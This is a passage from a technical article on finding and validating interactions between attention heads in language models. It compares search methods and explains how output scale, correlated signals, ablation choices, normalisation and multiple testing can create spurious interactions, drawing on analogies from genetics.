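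Searching in both directions reduced this randomness. Chen and colleagues ran three search programs with 30 random seeds each. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the IOI task, searching in both directions lowered the average number of differences between two runs by about 90 for one program, 22 for another and 5 for the third. Removing the two-direction circuits also damaged the model more than removing noising circuits of the same size. But the two kinds of circuit reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show theirs are better.

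The labels are only reliable if the two searches keep about the same number of connections. If noising keeps 100 and denoising keeps 60, many additive connections will appear only in the noising circuit and look like parts of an AND. But when two circuits are the same size, each contains the same number of connections that the other lacks. The comparison then labels as many connections AND as OR, whatever the model does, which makes it a poor way to count gates. The method also can't find an OR of two ANDs, because its parts all score zero under both noising and denoising.

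### Searching over sets

JuntaLearner, from *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), works without a known primary set or a list of gates. It gives each head a number that controls how likely the head is to be chosen. At each step, it draws several sets of heads, noises each set and adjusts the numbers to favour sets that cause larger losses. It starts with large sets, which are likely to include both routes of an OR, and gradually moves to smaller ones. It then ranks the heads by how much they contributed during the run.

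The program can also hold some later components at their original values so that they can't compensate for the noised heads. The paper calls these components witnesses, a term from the philosophy of causation. In the story of the two rock-throwers, the witness is the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as a cause. In the IOI circuit, noising the name movers as a group gives a score of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. Averaging over random choices of witnesses reverses the order, to 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

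Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared rankings on five tasks in three language models. The removal score is the loss from noising the top-ranked heads, as a share of the loss from noising all heads. Faithfulness is again the share of performance that remains after noising all the other heads. Specificity is the removal score minus the average damage to other tasks. All three scores are averages over circuits of different sizes, weighted toward small ones.

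| Ranking | Removal | Faithfulness | Specificity | Lowest specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, default | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Noising one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Noising one head at a time, signs ignored | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

With its default settings, JuntaLearner barely beats noising one head at a time. Its advantage over the signed ranking is about 0.01, while keeping the signs of the single-head scores improves removal by 0.08. The tuned version does better, but it uses the settings that scored highest on each task, so its lead is probably too large. The default settings are also the ones with the best median score on these five tasks.

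Some evidence suggests that the sets themselves help. Within JuntaLearner, starting with large sets gave better predicted scores in all three models than training on single heads throughout. Witnesses were less useful, since holding all the eligible components fixed lowered every score in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it improved specificity but reduced removal and faithfulness.

JuntaLearner's clearest advantage is speed in large models, because the number of runs doesn't depend on the number of heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14–16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for noising every head separately. In the two smaller models, it was 2 to 8 times slower than separate noising. It also doesn't identify which heads interact. Two routes of an OR may both rank highly, but so may two unrelated heads with large separate effects.

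### Recovering a few large interactions from random masks

Another approach estimates the interactions themselves, assuming that only a few are large. Biologists use it to study fitness landscapes, which assign a measure such as growth rate to every combination of mutations. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) uses the Walsh expansion, the Fourier expansion at p = 0.5 with each component coded as 1 or −1. Each set of components has a coefficient, computed by multiplying the output under each mask by the codes of the components in the set, then averaging over all masks.

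Calculating every coefficient exactly takes 2ⁿ runs for n components, which is practical for a shortlist of ten (1,024 runs) but not for 144 heads. If only a few coefficients are large, compressed sensing can recover them from far fewer measurements. *Contrastive losses as generalized models of global epistasis* (2023) notes that several measured fitness landscapes have this property, and that it determines how many measurements are necessary. As a rule of thumb, recovering K large coefficients among N takes a small multiple of K ln(N/K) measurements. For GPT-2 small's heads, there are 10,441 coefficients, counting the constant, single and pairwise terms. If 50 of them were large, K ln(N/K) would be about 267, so several hundred to a thousand runs might be enough.

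*SPEX* (2025) adapts this idea to language models and can handle about 1,000 inputs, whereas an earlier framework for interaction scores could handle only about 20. The algorithm it builds on needed many changes, because the original version failed on every problem in the paper. SPEX uses Fourier coefficients partly because they are less sensitive to noise than interactions measured from the intact state. Such an interaction among k components adds and subtracts 2ᵏ outputs. If each output has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the result has a standard deviation of 2 for a pair and 16 for eight components. A Fourier coefficient averages its outputs, so with 256 masks its standard deviation is only 1/16.

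*ProxySPEX* (2025) needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX. It fits a set of decision trees to the outputs of masked runs and extracts the interactions from the trees. This works because large interactions among many inputs usually come with interactions among smaller groups of the same inputs. ProxySPEX can also be used on attention heads. *Higher-Order Interactions in Fitness Landscapes Are Sparse* (Eble, Joswig and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern in biology, where higher-order interactions were few and often arose from lower-order ones.

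Some mechanisms don't fit these assumptions. An XOR has a pairwise term at p = 0.5 but no single terms, so a tree that chooses one input at a time has no reason to start with either part. An OR with many routes has a different problem:

OR of two = ¾ + ¼x₁ + ¼x₂ − ¼x₁x₂

OR of eight = 255/256, plus 255 terms with coefficients of ±1/256

The OR of eight isn't sparse at all in this expansion. Measured from the intact state, it has only one interaction term, but noise affects that term the most. A researcher who expects many redundant routes should vary the removal rate between runs. If each run's rate is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, all eight routes are off in one run in nine on average, compared with one in 256 at a fixed rate of one half.

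*Beyond Tokens* also checks a fitted model by comparing its predicted coefficients with the true ones, separately for single terms, pairs, triples and so on. An ordinary R² could be high only because the single terms are right. For a network, the researcher could run all 256 combinations of eight components and compare the results with the trees' predictions. The measure divides by the spread among the coefficients of each order, so it is undefined for the eight-way term, which is the only one of its order.

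### Interaction indices and second derivatives

The Shapley interaction index extends Shapley values to pairs. It averages the interaction between two components over every subset of the others that could be present, giving each subset size equal weight. For an OR of n routes, a pair interacts only when all the other routes are off, and the index has magnitude 1/(n − 1). With eight routes that is 1/7, which is much easier to detect than a Fourier coefficient of 1/256. SPEX can calculate this kind of index from its Fourier coefficients. Calculating it directly is slow, and *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) estimated that an approximate version would take 1,000 hours for all pairs of 500 inputs on 1,000 examples.

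Their own method, Integrated Hessians, applies integrated gradients twice. The first pass gives each input a score, and the second measures how much each other input contributed to that score. For inputs i and j that move from a baseline of 0 to 1, the interaction is

Γᵢⱼ = ∫∫ αβ × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

with the second derivative taken at the point where all inputs equal αβ, and α and β both running from 0 to 1. For the product x₁x₂, the second derivative is always 1 and the interaction is +¼. For the smooth lamp x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, it is −¼. Ordinary integrated gradients gives each input ½ in both cases, so the second pass distinguishes an AND from an OR. (The signs are the reverse of those for losses from removal.)

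Using a path also helps when the output has a ceiling. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), the second derivatives at (1, 1) are zero, but the path from (0, 0) crosses the bend where the output stops rising. The function has no second derivative at that bend, so Janizek and colleagues first replace it with a smooth curve. As the curve approaches the original function, the interaction approaches −0.17. They designed the method for a network's inputs, however, and using it on components would require moving all their activations together along a path, which may pass through states that no real input produces.

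### Choosing a method for the budget

The choice depends on what the researcher already knows and on the number of runs. Unless stated otherwise, the table gives the number of runs per prompt for the heads of GPT-2 small.

| Starting point | Method | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some members of the mechanism are known | Conditional co-ablation | 283 runs | The starting set is wrong |
| Up to ten suspects | Every combination | At most 1,024 runs | A partner isn't on the list |
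| A program that searches for circuits | Gate labels from noising and denoising | About twice the usual search | Additive connections look like gates |
| No suspects, small model | Every pair | 10,296 runs | An OR has three or more routes |
| No suspects, few large interactions expected | ProxySPEX | Depends on how many are large | It misses XORs and wide ORs |
| A ranking is enough, large model | JuntaLearner | 14–16 minutes in Llama-3.1-8B | It doesn't name the partners |

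Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small takes little enough compute to be the default. In Llama-3.1-8B, where testing all pairs would take 26 hours, combining methods is faster. At the speed Gong and colleagues measured, testing each head in 50 random contexts would take about 2.5 hours and show which heads interact with something. Conditional co-ablation starting from one of those heads would take another six minutes, and testing all combinations of the ten best candidates another three. If removing one head reveals no partners, the mechanism may be an OR with three or more routes. The researcher can then remove all the heads the first test identified and restore them in groups to see which groups bring the behaviour back.

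## Ruling out interactions created by the measurement

A search can return components that don't interact in the network, because the output scale, correlated signals, the choice of replacement values and chance can each make the measured joint loss differ from the sum of the single losses.

### Output scale

As Clayton pointed out for disease risks, effects that multiply on one scale add on a logarithmic scale. If each of two gene variants doubles a trait, together they raise it from 1 to 4, but each adds 1 to its base-2 logarithm.

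A language model's final softmax can create an interaction in the same way. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, and heads A and B each add 2 to the logit difference d. The probability of the first token is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

| Intact model | Output measure | Both heads on | One removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Logit difference | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Confident | Probability | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.500 | +0.28 |
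| Undecided | Logit difference | 0 | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| Undecided | Probability | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.018 | −0.28 |

The heads' effects add exactly in logits. In probability, the heads look like an OR when the intact model is confident and like an AND when it is undecided. In log probability, the interaction is +0.46 in both cases.

Geneticists call the equivalent pattern global epistasis. *Soft Modes as a Predictive Framework for Low Dimensional Biological Systems* gives a compact formula for it:

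g = θ₁s₁ + θ₂s₂ + …

F = φ(g)

Here s is 1 if an organism carries a mutation and 0 otherwise, θ is the mutation's effect on a hidden quantity g, and φ is a single curve that converts g into the measured trait F. *Global epistasis on fitness landscapes* gives the example F = 1 − exp(−g). If two mutations each add 1 to g, the first raises F from 0 to 0.63 and the second raises it only to 0.86, although neither mutation changes the other's effect on g.

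In *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, Sailer and Harms (2017) estimated this curve for seven experimental datasets and corrected for it. Five of the seven had a non-linear scale, but significant interactions among several mutations remained in all seven. A network researcher can make a similar check by fitting an additive model to random masks and plotting the measured outputs against its predictions. A single non-linear scale may explain the interactions if the points follow one curve, but it can't if masks with the same predicted output give clearly different measured outputs.

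### When a change of scale hides a mechanism

Changing the scale can also remove a real interaction. An attention head multiplies a copied signal by an attention weight, but if both are positive, taking the logarithm turns their product into a sum. If restoring either of two components always raises the output, some increasing scale makes that pair exactly additive. Suppose the output is 0 with neither of two partly redundant routes, 0.9 with either one and 0.99 with both. On the scale −log₁₀(1 − y), these values become 0, 1 and 2, so the redundancy no longer shows.

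No strictly increasing change of scale can remove the interaction between the lamp's two switches. The output is the same with one switch on as with both, so turning off either switch alone still causes zero loss, while turning off both still causes a nonzero loss. An XOR interaction also remains, because the direction of one switch's effect depends on the other switch.

The curve in global epistasis can fit more mechanisms because it can be flat. It fits the lamp perfectly with g = x₁ + x₂ and φ(g) = min(1, g), where the curve's ceiling represents the OR. *Environmental modulation of global epistasis in a drug resistance fitness landscape* notes that a few strong interactions between genes, or many widespread ones, can produce the patterns of global epistasis. A good fit to one curve therefore doesn't rule out specific interactions.

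It is safest to choose the scale before seeing the results and to correct only for steps outside the mechanism, such as the final softmax. A non-linear step in the middle of the network may be part of what the researcher wants to explain. Logit differences are a sensible default because components add their outputs to the residual stream.

The choice of measure can change the kinds of results that papers report. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small using 15,840 combinations of settings taken from existing software, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The most common description, at 41%, placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the second most common, at 28%, placed it in late layers. Two analyses chosen at random gave different descriptions 73% of the time. This fell to 59% when both used the same output metric, but only to 70% when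 they used the same ablation method.

The choice of measure may matter more when the intervention is stronger. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) tested how well a simplified digit classifier matched the original after some internal values were swapped between images. With up to 20% of values swapped, three measures of agreement gave statistically indistinguishable results. With 50% swapped, agreement was 0.67 by predicted digit and 0.58 by a measure based on the full set of probabilities, and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

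### Correlated signals

Phantom epistasis occurs when an unmeasured variant with a purely additive effect looks like an interaction between two measured ones. *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies* illustrates it with eight genomes. Two carry neither marker, two carry only marker 1, two carry only marker 2 and two carry both. The two genomes with both markers are also the only ones with a third variant, z, which alone affects the trait. A geneticist who hasn't measured z fits

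trait = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂

and finds that β₁ and β₂ are zero while β₁₂ equals the effect of z. This looks like a perfect AND, although neither marker does anything.

An imperfect match is enough, as long as z correlates with x₁x₂ after accounting for x₁ and x₂ separately. The variant can even be carried by the people who have neither marker. If o is 1 for those people and 0 for everyone else, then x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ + o − 1, so leaving out o also creates an interaction term.

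A well-known 2014 study reported interactions affecting gene activity in human blood, 30 of which replicated in two other datasets. Its genotyping measured about 530,000 variants and left many others unmeasured. Wood, Tuke and colleagues then sequenced the whole genomes of 450 people for *Another explanation for apparent epistasis* (2014). They replicated many of the interactions, but a single third variant could explain each one. *Retraction Note* (Hemani, Shakhbazov and colleagues, 2021) withdrew the original study.

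Hemani and colleagues first replied that this couldn't explain interactions between distant parts of the genome. They later found that an imperfectly measured variant with a large additive effect can inflate the test statistic even for distant pairs of variants. Thirteen of the 14 authors agreed to the retraction.

Replication didn't protect against the error because the same markers can stand in for the same hidden variant in a new sample. Fish, Capra and Bush also found an alternative explanation for every interaction they examined in *Are Interactions between cis-Regulatory Variants Evidence for Biological Epistasis or Statistical Artifacts?* (2016), and replication didn't rule out some of these explanations. But in *Genetic interactions affecting human gene expression identified by variance association mapping*, 57 of 131 replicated interactions remained significant after the analysis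 controlled for known additive variants one at a time.

Two components can falsely appear to interact when both carry copies of a third component's signal. Suppose component C outputs 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, and the model's output equals C's signal. Heads A and B carry imperfect copies of that signal, with independent errors, but no later layer uses these copies. A researcher who leaves C out of the analysis and compares the output with the activations of A and B finds the following averages.

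| Error in each copy | Output when A and B are both 0 | When exactly one is 1 | When both are 1 | Apparent mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 1 on half the prompts where C is 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | AND |
| Reads 0 on half the prompts where C is 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | OR |

A false interaction can appear whenever a researcher looks for interactions in recorded activations, for example with pairwise terms in a probe or correlations between dictionary features. Adding C to the regression removes it, but the researcher may not know about C. Intervening on A and B is a better test. If no later layer uses their copies, removing both has no effect. If later layers use the copies and either one is enough, removing both reduces the output and the OR is real.

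### Unnatural internal states

Interventions avoid phantom interactions, but they can put the network into states it never reaches on real inputs. Human genetics has no close parallel to this problem.

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects of replacing a component's value. The replacement deletes information about the prompt, but it can also pass misleading information to later layers, for instance by causing them to process the prompt as if it were a different one. Li and Janson call this second effect spoofing and try to reduce it by searching for the constant replacement value that changes the model's predictions least. The table compares the resulting loss with the losses from standard methods for a typical head or MLP layer on the IOI task.

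| Method | Replacement value | Loss from the best constant, as a share of this method's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 11% |
| Mean ablation | The component's average over many prompts | 33% |
| Resample ablation | Its value on another prompt chosen at random | 18% |

The best constant contains no information about the particular prompt, so the extra loss from the other methods must come from spoofing. For zero ablation, this extra loss is about 89% of the measured loss.

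Mean ablation comes closest to the best constant, but it can hide interactions. McGrath and colleagues point out that mean ablation uses the average activation, whereas resample ablation averages the effects of many different activations. The difference matters when later layers are non-linear. Suppose signals a and b are both 1 on the clean prompt. On other prompts, both are 1 half the time and both are 0 the other half. The table shows the interaction for two simple gates.

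| Replacement for a and b | OR: the smaller of 1 and a + b | AND: the larger of 0 and a + b − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | +1 | −1 |
| Mean (0.5 each) | 0 | 0 |
| Values from two separate prompts | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Values from the same prompt | +0.5 | −0.5 |

With mean ablation, both gates look additive. Resampling from separate prompts reveals the interactions, but it also creates combinations that never occur naturally, such as a = 1 and b = 0.

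McGrath and colleagues consider resample ablation probably the most principled method because it uses naturally occurring activations. That advantage weakens when a researcher combines parts of several activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with natural activations that fill a circle of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, 1.41r from its centre. Grant, Han and colleagues call such a change harmless if later layers ignore it and pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs don't use.

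Removing heads can make them appear to interact through a pathway that the intact model never uses. Suppose a neuron turns on only when its input exceeds 1.5, which never happens when the intact model runs on real prompts. Suppose also that removing either of two heads alone raises this input from 0 to 1, so the neuron stays off. Removing both raises it to 2, so the neuron turns on and changes the output.

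Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways of this kind in four language models and tested ways to tell which of the interventions that produced the expected answer had relied on one. The distance from the altered activation to its nearest natural neighbour predicted this poorly, with an AUROC of at most 0.62 on any task and below 0.5 for every model on a task about pronouns.

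A better test keeps every later neuron within the range it shows on natural prompts that give the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The test reached an AUROC of at least 0.82 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one task and one method that could not use the main signal. Such dependence therefore seems uncommon in ordinary patching, but these tests changed one activation at a time, and removing many heads together can move a model further from its natural states.

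### Rescaling by normalisation layers

Layer normalisation can create an interaction even when every later component stays fixed. Rushing and Nanda give the effect of removing a head in the last layer as

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

where S and S′ are the normalisation scales before and after the removal. If the scale falls, S/S′ is above 1 and the first term amplifies whatever remains.

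Suppose the residual stream has length 10 in the direction of the correct answer and length 10 at right angles to it. Two heads each contribute 3 to the answer direction, and the original logit is 10.

| Normalisation scale | Logit with both heads | One removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at its original value | 10 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Recalculated after each removal | 10 | 8.11 | 5.25 | +0.97 |

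The heads now look partly redundant, although no backup head has taken over their work.

The type of ablation affects how often the normalisation scale falls. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most to the correct prediction. The scale fell on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the scale fixed. Running the experiment with and without a fixed scale shows how much of an interaction comes from rescaling.

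### Many pairs and few prompts

Even a sound measurement can give a large interaction by chance if the researcher tests enough pairs. Suppose no pair of heads in GPT-2 small interacts on average, but each pair's measured interaction varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. With 25 prompts, each pair's average has a standard error of 0.1 logits. If the errors were independent across pairs, the largest of the 10,296 averages would be about 0.4 logits from zero.

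Geneticists face a more extreme version of this problem when they test pairs of variants for interactions. A study with 530,000 variants has about 140 billion pairs, so a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, lowers a 5% threshold to about 4 × 10⁻¹³. The stricter threshold prevents most false positives but also misses many real interactions.

In networks, the correction is affordable. Asiaee uses a simple confidence interval whose width is proportional to

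√(ln(2K/δ)/n)

for K tests, n prompts and a permitted error rate of δ. At δ = 0.05, correcting for all 10,296 pairs makes the interval 1.9 times as wide as for a single test. Restoring the original width takes about 3.5 times as many prompts. Asiaee also provides intervals that remain valid if the researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look clear, which ordinary intervals do not.

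Another option is to limit the share of reported findings that are false. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) does this with knockoffs, artificial features that imitate the correlations of the real ones but have no connection of their own to the label being predicted. The method selected 129 features with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. That limit holds on average over repeated studies, so this particular list could exceed it. The method tests whether single features predict a label and would need changes to test interactions. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists multiple-testing methods for circuits as future work.

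A Bonferroni correction controls false positives, but the largest estimate is still likely to be too high because the researcher selected it for being large. Measuring the same interaction on new prompts gives a fairer estimate. If the original prompts all come from a few templates, the new ones should use different templates as well as different names.

Comparisons with random components also need care. In Mahale's study, random circuits seemed to give more consistent descriptions than the discovered ones, with a disagreement rate of 68% compared with 73%, because large random circuits touched every component and so all received the same description. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size, the discovered ones disagreed 27% of the time and the random ones 42%.

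### Checks for a reported interaction

A reported interaction should survive four checks.

1. **A second output scale.** Measure the interaction in logit differences and in probabilities. If it appears only in probabilities, the final softmax probably created it.

2. **A second ablation type.** Compare mean ablation with resampling both components from the same prompt, and repeat each with the normalisation scale fixed. An interaction that appears only with zero ablation is doubtful, but its absence with mean ablation alone doesn't rule out an OR or an AND.

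3. **Held-out prompts.** Choose the components on one set of prompts and report the size of the interaction on another.

4. **Matched random sets.** Compare the result with sets that have the same number of components, at similar depths and with similar single effects, as in the control for conditional co-ablation. If the interaction is larger than in all of 99 matched sets, the probability of that happening by chance is about 1%.
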